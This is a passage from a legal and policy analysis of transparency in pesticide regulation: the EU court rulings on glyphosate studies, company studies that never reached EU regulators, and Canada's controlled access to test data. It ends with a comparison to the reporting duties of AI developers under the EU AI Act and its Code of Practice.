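The second case began in the Netherlands, where a bee-protection association called Bijenstichting asked the national pesticide authority for 84 documents. Bayer, which held many of the authorisations concerned, objected that disclosure would infringe its copyright and expose commercial secrets. The authority agreed to release 35 documents, including laboratory studies of how the insecticide imidacloprid affects bees and measurements of residues in soil, pollen, nectar and honey. Bijenstichting and Bayer both appealed, and the Dutch courts asked the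 Court of Justice what "information on emissions" meant.

The Court of Justice decided both cases on 23 November 2016. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016) sets out its reading:

- Spraying a pesticide is an emission, just as a factory's discharge is.
- The emission may lie in the future, as long as it is foreseeable when people use the product under normal or realistic conditions.
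- Information on emissions includes data on their medium- and long-term effects as well as what is released, where and in what quantity.
- It also includes whatever the public needs to check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly.

Both laboratory and field studies can qualify, but the court excluded purely hypothetical emissions, giving the example of those from tests that use far more of a product than its authorisation allows.

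The Court of Justice also found the General Court's test in the Greenpeace case too loose. Information has to concern emissions or be relevant to them, and a link, even a direct one, is not enough. Otherwise authorities could hardly ever protect commercial secrets in environmental documents. The Court of Justice therefore sent the case back for a new decision.

Bayer and the German government had argued that a broad reading would violate the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and Article 39(3) of TRIPS. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU C‑442/14 / Judgment* (2016), the court answered that TRIPS allows disclosure necessary to protect the public, and that EU legislators were entitled to decide that environmental protection justified disclosing emissions information. The court added that the rule does not cover all the data in a dossier, or even every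 study a company carried out to get its product approved. If an authority can separate the emissions data from the rest of a document, it has to release only those data.

The Dutch case also benefited companies, because one that had not asked for confidentiality during the approval procedure could still object years later, when somebody requested the file. Under the Stockholm code, by contrast, a submitter must label the passages it wants protected when it hands them over.

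### The unpublished glyphosate studies

The 2016 judgments did not settle whether ordinary toxicity studies on laboratory animals relate to emissions. Two requests for glyphosate studies raised the question directly, and the General Court decided both cases on 7 March 2019.

The first request came from Anthony Tweedale, an environmental consultant. According to the EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), he asked in April 2014 for the full reports and raw data from two studies on pregnant rabbits, which he described as the key studies behind glyphosate's acceptable daily intake. He wrote that public summaries either did not exist or lacked the details of methods and results he needed to judge the studies' reliability. EFSA consulted the studies' owners and refused, reasoning that disclosure would reveal the owners' scientific know-how and commercial strategy, including how they put a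 dossier together.

In October 2017, while the lawsuit was pending, EFSA released the raw data and the results in tables and figures. It withheld the introductions, the sections on materials and methods, the test protocols and the certificates of good laboratory practice.

The second request came from Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament in March 2016. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), they first asked for every document used in EFSA's review, about 1,500 studies, then limited the request to studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA counted 182 of these, of which 100 were already public, and later put the number of unpublished ones at 75. It released the raw data and results tables for the unpublished studies, but not the methods or the discussion of results. The four members went to court over the 12 studies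 they considered most crucial.

EFSA's compromise left an unusual gap because it released data without a full account of how the laboratories had produced them. In the American debate of the 1980s, industry groups had wanted the public to see summaries without the data. To interpret a table showing three tumours in the untreated animals and seven at the highest dose, for example, a toxicologist also needs to know how the animals received the substance, how pure it was and how the pathologist examined the tissue. EFSA maintained that outsiders could check its assessment with the material available to them.

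The General Court annulled both refusals without deciding whether EFSA was right about that. It found that the studies related to emissions, so the public had a right to them without having to show that it needed them.

The court reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and that residues are present in plants, water and food. Authorities had used the rabbit studies to raise the acceptable daily intake, the amount people can safely consume each day, from 0.3 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Sweden, supporting Tweedale, pointed out that a higher limit means authorities will accept more glyphosate in food. Authorities had used the 12 rat and mouse studies to determine whether glyphosate had to be classified as a carcinogen, which would have prevented the EU from renewing its approval.

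EFSA pointed out that the laboratories had given the animals much higher doses than people encounter, and that the Court of Justice had excluded tests of excessive doses. The General Court replied that a study's purpose matters more than the laboratory conditions. It reasoned that if high doses made these studies hypothetical, then EFSA had based its conclusions about people on hypothetical data.

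That reply is not entirely convincing, because toxicologists routinely use high doses to draw conclusions about low ones. But the two positions can be reconciled if the exclusion concerns how much of a product the user applies. It would then cover a trial in which researchers spray a field with five times the permitted amount, but not a rat study meant to find what is safe for people. On this reading, most of the studies behind an acceptable intake or a cancer classification are open to the public. FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) reports that EFSA called the ruling important because it guides everyone who has to interpret the access rules.

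Both judgments came about 15 months after the Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate in December 2017, too late to affect that decision. Tweedale's judgment came almost five years after his first request, partly because the General Court suspended his case until the Court of Justice had ruled in 2016.

### Where the rule stops

The groups had lost the Greenpeace case a few months before, in November 2018. By then the dispute covered only the purity of glyphosate, its impurities, the analysis of production batches and the exact composition of products. *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization* (Campbell and Burchi, 2018) summarises the judgment. The groups argued that people had to know the impurities to find out which toxic substances reached the environment. The General Court answered that the products a member state authorises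 may differ greatly, in composition and use, from those examined at EU level, so the withheld information did not describe foreseeable emissions and was at most linked to them. Seven industry associations from Europe, the United States and elsewhere had intervened on the Commission's side.

This reasoning is more convincing for the composition of finished products than for impurities. A national product may contain different solvents from those in the product examined at EU level, but an impurity in a manufacturer's glyphosate will probably be in every product made from it. The Commission's earlier point, that it had already released information on the relevant impurities, is a stronger reason for withholding information on the others.

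The rule may also be hard to apply to products other than pesticides. The General Court accepted that selling a product does not generally mean it will enter the environment, but treated pesticides differently because using them releases them. A chemical sealed inside a machine would be a harder case. Morvillo (2019), in *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*, thought this feature of pesticides limited how far the judgments could extend to areas such as medicines or other chemicals. She also noted that the court had relied on broad principles of openness and democratic accountability, which could support a wider application.

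The presumption overrides commercial interests but not personal privacy. EFSA withheld the names and signatures of people mentioned in the rabbit studies, and Tweedale dropped his claim to them.

A criminal court in Foix, France, questioned the validity of the EU's pesticide law, partly because of the limits on public access to dossiers. In *Case C-616/17* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union found nothing that made the law invalid.

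### Publication before a decision

Even with a favourable rule, someone who wanted a study had to know it existed, request it and perhaps sue. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) largely removed this burden. Its preamble refers to a European citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate, whose supporters had raised concerns about the secrecy of industry studies. The regulation covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified food and other products on which EFSA gives advice. It took effect on 27 March 2021, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *New EU Transparency Regulation on Risk Assessment in the Food Chain* notes. It does not apply to earlier applications, so readers still have to request unpublished studies from older files.

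EFSA must now publish the scientific data supporting an application as early as possible in its assessment. A company that wants to keep something secret has to ask when it applies, and show that disclosure could harm its interests to a significant degree. It can make that claim only for items on a closed list:

- how it makes the product, except for details relevant to safety;
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer;
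- its suppliers, market shares and business strategy;
- the quantities of the product's ingredients, again except for details relevant to safety.

The list of information that can be kept confidential under pesticide law also includes impurities that do not matter for safety, the analysis of production batches and the complete composition of a product. In 2018, the General Court allowed the Commission to withhold nearly the same items. The list does not include the methods and results of toxicity studies.

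The company submits a full version of its application and a version without the passages it wants to protect. EFSA publishes the second version once it has accepted the application as valid, and then examines each claim. It has ten weeks to decide. If it intends to reject a claim, it must first tell the company, which can respond or withdraw the application. A company that loses can ask EFSA to reconsider and then go to court. (For a new active substance, the member state assessing the application decides on the claims, using the same list.)

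EU law, like the Stockholm code, lets a submitter withdraw if it cannot get the protection it wants. But a manufacturer that withdraws from the Stockholm committee's review can go on selling its chemical, while one that withdraws an EU application gives up the approval it was seeking. EU law also requires the applicant to prove that its product is safe. Legislators could therefore require publication with little risk that companies would stop sending studies, whereas a panel that depends on voluntary submissions has less leverage over them.

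EFSA may have to disclose information even after accepting a confidentiality claim, if authorities need to act urgently to protect health or the environment or, in exceptional cases, if the information concerns foreseeable health effects. The older access laws also remain in force, so someone can still request a passage that EFSA has agreed to protect and argue that it relates to emissions.

Early publication gives outsiders a chance to influence the assessment. As soon as EFSA publishes the studies, it must ask the public whether other relevant data exist. It can extend its deadline by up to seven weeks if it needs time to consider the answers. When a company applies to renew an approval, EFSA also consults the public on the design of the studies the company plans to run. In serious controversies, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies to verify the evidence. Separately, companies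 must notify EFSA of studies when they commission them, because the results might otherwise never reach it.

Governments outside the EU also benefit. A small regulator that has never received a company's dossier can read the studies EFSA publishes and judge JMPR's conclusions against them, although only for products for which companies seek approval in Europe.

### Rivals, copyright and exclusive use

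Companies objected to greater access mainly because they feared their competitors. The Food Packaging Forum's *EU court decides on access to information in environmental matters* reported that, after the 2016 judgments, Cefic, the European chemical industry association, warned of a potentially dangerous precedent and a high competitive risk for companies whose confidential information lost protection.

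The law protects companies against some uses of a published dossier by rivals better than others. To copy the product, a rival would need the manufacturing process, which the company can still keep secret. To get its own product approved in the EU, it would need the right to rely on the studies, which exclusive use prevents until the exclusivity period ends. Under the regulation, publication does not affect intellectual property or the rules protecting companies' investment in data. Before opening the studies, readers must acknowledge that access does not include permission to exploit them.

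Copyright adds a weaker protection. It can stop a competitor from copying a study report into its own application, but it protects only the report's text, not the facts in it, so anyone may write, for example, that a dose of 50 milligrams caused no harm in rabbits.

The protection is weakest abroad, because a competitor could download a study from EFSA's website and submit it in a country that does not recognise exclusive use. The owner would then have to rely on that country's copyright law or its regulator's goodwill. The acknowledgement on EFSA's website will hardly deter a firm that expects no lawsuit. JMPR's notice to national regulators has the same weakness, but JMPR publishes only summaries, while EFSA publishes whole studies. The risk of such use abroad is probably the industry's best remaining argument, and it concerns unfair approvals rather than secrecy. Governments could address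 it by agreeing to reject applications that use another company's studies without permission.

In the Tweedale case, EFSA argued that a dossier reveals its owner's know-how in compiling it. This argument is harder to assess. A competitor could learn from a successful application which tests to run and how to present them. But according to the EU regulation, submitted studies usually follow internationally recognised principles, so much of their design is probably not secret.

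### Canada's controlled access

Canada lets people inspect confidential test data on pesticides under section 43 of its Pest Control Products Act. Applicants must state their purpose in a sworn statement or statutory declaration and promise not to use the data to register a product anywhere, or let others do so. Researchers complained that these conditions made independent reanalysis difficult. In June 2024 the government proposed a second route for researchers, which Health Canada's *Accessing Confidential Test Data Under Pest Control Products Regulations* (2024) explains. The table compares it with the EU system.

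| | EU publication | Canadian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the studies | Anyone | Residents of Canada who prove their identity and describe their research |
| When | Early in the assessment | After the final decision, or at the proposed decision for reviews of existing products begun since 2022 |
| For how long | No limit | Up to five years, after which the researcher must destroy the data |
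| Where | Anywhere | Only in Canada, in secure storage and not in the cloud |

Under the Canadian proposal, researchers would receive the data themselves. The regulator would ask companies to submit new studies in a format that allows copying, such as a spreadsheet, so that researchers could run their own statistics. Teams could apply jointly and share the data among their members. The regulator would tell the company that it had granted access but not name the researcher, which should make it harder for companies to put pressure on critics. The regulator could refuse access to anyone it reasonably believed would use the data to register a product, and breaking the rules would be an offence.

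Health Canada justified these controls partly by its duty under TRIPS to protect test data against disclosure and unfair commercial use. The Court of Justice had found that TRIPS allowed the EU's disclosure rule. Both positions are consistent with the exceptions in Article 39(3).

Canada would also accept broader secrecy claims. Under its guidance, some testing methods, and even some combined information on a product's safety, could count as trade secrets. Companies would have to explain whether information was already public and what harm disclosure would cause, but the regulator would decide whether it qualified as confidential test data. The regulator would remove manufacturing details and other confidential business information before giving anyone access.

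The Canadian approach gives companies better protection against foreign competitors, since nobody may take the data out of the country. Its main drawback is that the results are harder to check. A researcher could publish general findings, but not the data or anything that would let a reader reconstruct them. If a reanalysis found more tumours than the company had reported, another scientist would have to apply separately for the same files to confirm it. A scientist living outside Canada could not apply at all, even one advising a government deciding whether to allow the same pesticide.

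## Pesticide studies that never reached European regulators

Access rules in Europe and Canada cover only the studies that a regulator holds. In March 2022 two scientists in Sweden, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, learned of a 2001 rat study on a form of glyphosate that EFSA had never received. They then checked studies of the same type and found that about a quarter were missing from the European files.

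These studies test for developmental neurotoxicity, which is harm to the developing brain and nervous system. A laboratory gives a pesticide to female rats during pregnancy and while they nurse, then tests the offspring's behaviour and measures parts of their brains. The test is expensive and uses many animals, and EU law does not require it for every pesticide. The US regulator, the EPA, asked for it in several of the cases below.

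### The 2001 glyphosate study

The study concerned glyphosate-trimesium, a glyphosate salt then sold in Europe. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reports that two weeks after birth, rats whose mothers had received 25 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day were 45–72% less active than untreated rats. The laboratory dismissed this as incidental. EPA disagreed in 2005 and set the highest harmless dose at 10 milligrams. The EU had based its acceptable daily intake for this salt on a harmless dose of 21 milligrams, so the study could have cut that acceptable intake by about half.

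The study's relevance to the glyphosate sold today is less certain. The salt splits in water into glyphosate and trimesium, and either could have caused the effect. The European Chemicals Agency confirmed the effect but could not tell whether the substance or impurities in it were responsible. Mie and Rudén think the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity. They mainly objected that the companies seeking to renew glyphosate's approval, including the study's sponsor, Syngenta, had not mentioned the study. If the companies thought it irrelevant, they could have said so and let EFSA decide.

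### Comparing the American and European files

*Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) measured how common such omissions were, using a list of studies that did not depend on what companies had told the EU. Mie and Rudén compiled the list from four collections of studies submitted to EPA and added three studies they knew from other sources. They kept only full-scale tests that followed official guidelines and examined active substances, leaving out pilot studies, tests of breakdown products and academic research. They also excluded substances without agricultural uses, substances for which no company had sought EU approval, and those whose dossier summary was not on EFSA's public website.

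That left 35 studies. The most recent EU dossiers omitted nine of them (26%), and Mie and Rudén could not find a justification for any of the omissions. They then searched assessment reports, records of expert meetings and other documents to find out when European authorities had learned of each study and whether it had made a difference.

| Substance | Date of study | How EU authorities learned of it | Regulatory impact, according to Mie and Rudén |
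|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | 2005, repeated 2007 | Austria requested it between 2016 and 2018 | Lower safety limits |
| Ethoprophos | 2004 | EFSA noticed the gap in 2017 | Contributed to refusal of renewal |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | Someone informed Germany in about 2017 | Contributed to a hazard classification |
| Fluazinam | 2005 | A draft EU assessment included it in 2021 | Potential |
| Fenamidone | 2005 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |
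| Glyphosate-trimesium | 2001 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |
| Pyridaben | 2007 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |
| Fenamiphos | 2004 | Mie and Rudén commented in a 2018 consultation | None |
| Buprofezin | About 2002 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Unknown |

By this account, two academics brought five of the nine studies to EFSA's attention. Bayer disputes one of the five, saying it had told EU authorities that the fenamidone study existed. For fenamiphos, the company applying for renewal had asked EFSA to waive any requirement for such a study, although one had existed since 2004.

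Seven of the nine studies had an actual or potential impact, but this does not mean seven decisions were wrong. Mie and Rudén called an impact potential if a study could plausibly lower a safety limit or support a hazard classification. They deliberately used a low threshold because EU law requires companies to submit any information on potentially harmful effects.

The 26% is also rough, since each study accounts for nearly three percentage points. The method cannot detect studies that a company withheld from both regulators. The rate may not apply to other kinds of test, because a company can more easily leave out a study that the rules do not routinely require than a standard cancer study, whose absence an assessor would notice at once.

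Mie and Rudén could not establish why the companies had left the studies out, and they could not always tell which company was responsible. The company that pays for a study, its sponsor, is not necessarily the one that later applies for renewal. When the two companies differed, as with abamectin, ethoprophos and fenamiphos, the sponsor may have failed to tell the applicant about the study, or the applicant may have known about it and not submitted it.

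### What companies had to submit

Since 1991, EU rules have required a dossier to contain "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted". A company may leave out information that is not scientifically necessary, but it must justify the omission. Companies did not have to carry out a developmental neurotoxicity study unless other evidence called for one, but they had to submit any they had or explain why they left it out.

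Companies have a separate reporting duty once a product is on the market. The 1991 rules required them to notify authorities immediately of new information on potentially dangerous effects. Since 2011 they have had to report information suggesting that a product no longer meets the approval criteria. Products containing four of the nine substances were on sale in Sweden when the study reports appeared, and no sponsor informed the Swedish Chemicals Agency.

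The companies read these duties more narrowly. Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* says the company always complied. In its view, companies have to report later results only if they are adverse enough to call an approval into question, and the rules contained no comparable duty for results that arrive between a dossier's submission and the decision on it. Bayer says it applied the same standard in that period anyway. According to VAN's *'Outrageous': MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian article, Syngenta's Alexandra Brand told the European Parliament that the company had not submitted its studies because they were not mandatory and, in its judgement, provided no new information.

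Bayer's argument about timing has some merit for the original approvals, because the company filed its dossiers on ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, two years before it completed the studies. But the timing does not explain why the studies were still missing from the 2016 renewal dossiers, when another company was the applicant.

Syngenta's argument is weaker because it lets the company decide which studies are relevant. The rule on justifications seems designed to prevent that, since a company can't explain why it left out a study without revealing that the study exists. None of the companies said they had submitted such a justification, according to e-mc2.gr's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, also reprinted from the Guardian.

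Officials were not entirely consistent either. In June 2023 a European Commission spokesperson described a duty to submit "all available adverse data", which is closer to the companies' reading than to Mie and Rudén's. In July Claire Bury, a senior Commission official, told Parliament that withholding the studies had breached the companies' legal obligations. In its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products*, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) noted that the type of study withheld is not always mandatory, but thought companies should generally submit every study they have.

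### Abamectin: lower limits after a long delay

Syngenta sponsored a study of the insecticide abamectin in 2005. The brain measurements were unreliable, so it sponsored another in 2007. It did not give either study to the EU before the original approval decision in 2008 or when it applied to change the conditions of approval in 2013. Five other companies filed the renewal dossier in 2016, again without mentioning the studies. Austria, which was assessing the dossier for the EU, eventually requested them from Syngenta.

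By then, JMPR and other agencies had based their long-term safety limits on these studies. European officials could probably have found the studies in JMPR's published evaluations.

The rats received 0.12, 0.2 or 0.4 milligrams per kilogram a day. Even at the lowest dose, the offspring weighed less and the females reached sexual maturity late, so the study did not find a harmless dose. EFSA used 0.12 milligrams as the starting point for a lower acceptable daily intake and a lower limit on short-term intake, such as over a single day. Some earlier uses of abamectin, such as on apples, could expose people to more than the new short-term limit, and the renewal of March 2023 led to restrictions on them or an end to their authorisation.

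Syngenta said it had conducted the studies for its American application and that they contained no new toxicological information. EFSA used them to set new limits, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. Mie told Parliament that in one case decisions had come 18 years late, which matches the time between the first abamectin study and the renewal. The delay was 16 years if counted from the more reliable 2007 study.

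### Ethoprophos: two readings of one study

Bayer tested the insecticide ethoprophos in its own laboratory and issued the report in 2004. In January 2005 an evaluation for EPA concluded that the substance had affected behaviour at every dose. Bayer's report had apparently not drawn this conclusion. Male pups were more active than untreated ones 17 days after birth, and some failed to calm down during the test the way rats normally do. An EU evaluation of the same study, three months after the one for EPA, reported no behavioural effects in the offspring at any dose, and the EU approved ethoprophos in 2007.

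European reviewers therefore had some account of the study in 2005, but not EPA's interpretation of it. Mie and Rudén do not know when Bayer learned of EPA's conclusions or when it sent its own summary to the EU. Bayer's version is difficult to match with theirs and may refer to a different study. Bayer says that a study required by the American authorities was still incomplete during the EU evaluation, and that the results agreed with a study it had already submitted.

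Bayer sold ethoprophos to AMVAC in 2010 and says it handed over all the studies. AMVAC's 2016 renewal dossier summarised the other seven reproductive and developmental studies that had supported the first approval, but omitted this study and EPA's evaluation. EFSA noticed the gap in 2017, and Mie and Rudén sent EFSA the EPA's conclusions, which EFSA adopted.

The EU refused to renew the approval in 2019. Mie and Rudén say the study contributed to that decision, but Bayer denies this. The EU also cited a high acute risk to birds and soil organisms, and EFSA could not rule out genetic damage, so the EU would probably have refused anyway. Bury told Parliament that none of the nine studies would have been a "decisive factor" in regulatory decisions. That is plausible for approvals such as this one, but the abamectin case shows that a study can change the intake regulators consider safe even if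 the product stays on the market.

### Chlorpyrifos: an effect missing from the report

EU authorities did receive the developmental neurotoxicity study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, but its summary was misleading, according to *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (Mie, Rudén and Grandjean, 2018). The three researchers obtained the full 1998 report, including the raw data, under Swedish freedom of information law.

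The laboratory had given pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram a day and reported effects on the offspring only at the highest dose. It attributed the smaller brains in that group to undernutrition, because the mothers had been ill and eaten less. Undernutrition should shrink the whole brain, so the laboratory compared the average change across the brain regions with the change in brain weight and found them similar. But damage to a single region may barely change the average. If one of nine measurements falls by 9% and the others do not change, the average falls by only 1%.

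Mie and colleagues instead divided each measurement by brain weight, an analysis the laboratory's report did not include. Relative to brain weight, the height of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 8–11% lower in pups of both sexes at the two lower doses than in untreated pups. The mothers in those groups showed no general signs of poisoning.

Employees of companies that made chlorpyrifos and of the laboratory group that tested it replied in Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019), in *Letter to the editor regarding "Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides"*. They wrote that the brains from the two lower-dose groups had spent 39 more days in preservative than the others, and that preservative shrinks tissue. They also pointed out that the animals behaved normally and that the difference was absent in adults at the middle dose. (Their letter declared no competing interests,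 but Juberg and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) disclosed that two of the five worked for Dow companies, which sold or made the product.)

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, answered that the study's description of its methods contradicted the claimed delay. Preservative is also not known to shrink only the cerebellum, and no other brain region was smaller at those doses. Records show that among adult females, the middle-dose brains spent longer in preservative, yet their cerebellums had not shrunk.

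European experts considered the reanalysis in April 2019. Spain, which was assessing chlorpyrifos for the EU, had proposed 1 milligram as the highest harmless dose for the pups, but all but one of the experts agreed that the study showed harm at 0.3 milligrams, the lowest dose tested, according to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019). EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the approval criteria, citing this harm, possible genetic damage and studies of exposed children.

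The study used only six animals of each sex at each dose and had other flaws. Even so, a regulator with only the laboratory's conclusions could not have found the effect. The problem does not seem confined to chlorpyrifos. For six of the nine studies missing from EU dossiers, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's highest harmless dose with the one a regulator later chose. The regulator's was lower in four of the six.

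### What confidentiality rules could not do

Stronger promises of secrecy would probably not have persuaded the companies to submit the nine studies to European regulators. They had already given the studies to the EPA, which publishes its reviews of such studies, so they probably weren't withholding them to hide the results from competitors. Confidentiality rules govern how a study is handled after it is submitted. A company that wants to avoid an unfavourable decision risks less by withholding a study than by submitting it under such rules.

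Rules on publishing dossiers can at least help outsiders find gaps. Mie and Rudén could make their comparison only because EPA's reviews and EFSA's dossier summaries were both public. Researchers elsewhere can also use a regulator's files. *Neonicotinoid pesticides* (Sass, Donley and Freese, 2024) reviewed unpublished studies on five insecticides, which manufacturers had submitted to EPA.

### Finding studies that already exist

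The simplest remedy is for regulators to compare lists of the studies they hold. Titles and dates would be enough for EFSA to ask the company for whatever it lacked, without any regulator passing on confidential data. Bernhard Url, then EFSA's director, said at the July 2023 hearing that he would welcome a systematic, automated way to share data across the Atlantic (Kottmayer, *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*).

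EFSA has since acquired a database that officials could compare with European dossiers as a first step in finding missing studies. In *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies*, Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues (2025) extracted the results of 104 studies from EPA's public reviews to check whether cheaper tests on cells give the same results as tests on rats. The database covers only one type of study, however, and no comparison of this kind can find a study that a company has never given to any regulator.

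Laboratory records could reveal studies that companies did not submit. Companies' safety studies must follow Good Laboratory Practice, quality rules that governments introduced after discovering fraud in American testing. National inspectors who check compliance can see a list of each laboratory's ongoing and completed studies. Mie and Rudén propose comparing these lists with the dossiers that companies submit to regulators. The comparison would include studies that a company stopped before the final report. A complete check would need many countries to cooperate, so they suggest starting with a few laboratories. The commercial risk seems small if the check covers only pesticides already on the market, because the lists would not reveal unannounced products.

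### Notifying studies before the results are known

Since March 2021, EU Regulation 2019/1381 has required companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of new studies before or when the work begins, and so before the company knows whether the results will be favourable. EFSA can later compare the notifications with the dossier and ask about any missing study.

The rule may not cover every such study. Mie and Rudén wrote in 2022 that it applies to studies meant to support an application for approval. A company might argue that this excludes a study it commissioned solely for American regulators. Syngenta said it had conducted the abamectin studies solely for that purpose.

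Notification also does not cover studies begun before March 2021, which make up most of the evidence. Of 318 conventional active substances approved in the EU when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had received their first approval in the previous five years. Companies generally reuse old studies when they apply for renewal.

Authorities discovered the abamectin and ethoprophos gaps during renewals, which may become less frequent. EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network minutes* (2026) mention a proposed provision allowing unlimited approval periods for active substances. Germany asked how updates to the guidance for assessors would work under this provision. Missing studies might also go undiscovered, because a company with an unlimited approval might never have to assemble a new dossier. Regulators would then have more reason to search for old studies systematically.

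### Penalties and who commissions the tests

National governments, not the Commission, can penalise a company for withholding a study. No country was known to have done so by July 2023, and no penalty has become known since. In the United States, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to submit certain safety data on a diabetes drug and agreed to pay a criminal fine of about $243 million.

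A fine would give companies a reason to search their archives before applying, but authorities could impose one only if they learned that a study existed. They would also have to prove who was at fault, which is difficult when one company has sold a pesticide to another. The law could make this easier by requiring the seller to list all the studies it sponsored at the time of sale and the buyer to submit that list with its next application.

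Mie and Rudén also want authorities to commission the studies themselves and recover the cost from the companies. A regulator would then know about every official study and could choose the laboratory and design. That could prevent disputes such as the one over fenamidone, where EPA had asked for a test in one strain of rat and Bayer submitted a test in another. EPA asked for parts of the study to be repeated, and Mie and Rudén could not establish whether they were.

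Having authorities plan and supervise the tests would address biased design and reporting as well as missing studies, but it would require the largest change. EFSA responded that the EU system places the burden of proving safety on the company that wants to sell the product. Authorities would also need staff for this work. Companies would presumably still run their own tests during product development, so a duty to report those results would still be necessary.

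## Confidential reports by AI companies under EU and US law

An AI developer needs no approval to release a model in the EU, California or New York. The law requires it to write certain documents, give some to an authority and publish others, and a developer that fails to do so mainly risks a fine. By contrast, a pesticide maker that leaves a study out of its dossier risks losing the approval it needs to sell the product.

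The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

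### What EU law makes developers write down

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data and the computing power used in training. Developers share this documentation with the AI Office or national authorities on request (Mondaq, *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*) rather than filing it routinely.

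Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The model's technical documentation must also describe the evaluations and their results.

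| Document | Who receives it | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The whole summary |
| Report of a serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing |
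| Model report (for developers that sign the Code of Practice) | The AI Office | A shortened version, in some cases |

The training summary is the only one of these that the Act itself makes public. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, so it reveals little about what a model can do.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how to assess or report a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

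The safety chapter commits a developer to write a model report before it releases a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and documents the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it first sends an interim version with its main reasons for going ahead.

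The AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, but the summary must still include a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment.

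Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners plan work with a dangerous pathogen. The AI Office could read how many people took part, how much better they did with the model and how the developer chose its threshold. The published summary could report only that the model stayed below the threshold. Its readers would learn less about the evidence than readers of JMPR's pesticide monographs, which at least give the doses and effects that the experts relied on.

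The AI Office depends on the developer's honesty too. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Unlike pesticide companies, AI developers do not have to announce an evaluation before they run it, so the AI Office has no list it can use to check a model report for missing tests.

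The code tries to make someone inside the company answerable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people it chooses must have enough staff, money and computing power, and access to information. This could prevent one department from writing the report without knowing about a test that another department ran, but it does little to stop a company from leaving out a result on purpose.

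### Requests for documents and access to models

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a developer has prepared, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The developer cannot refuse on the grounds that the answer contains a trade secret. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels let it learn about evidence that a developer has not mentioned.

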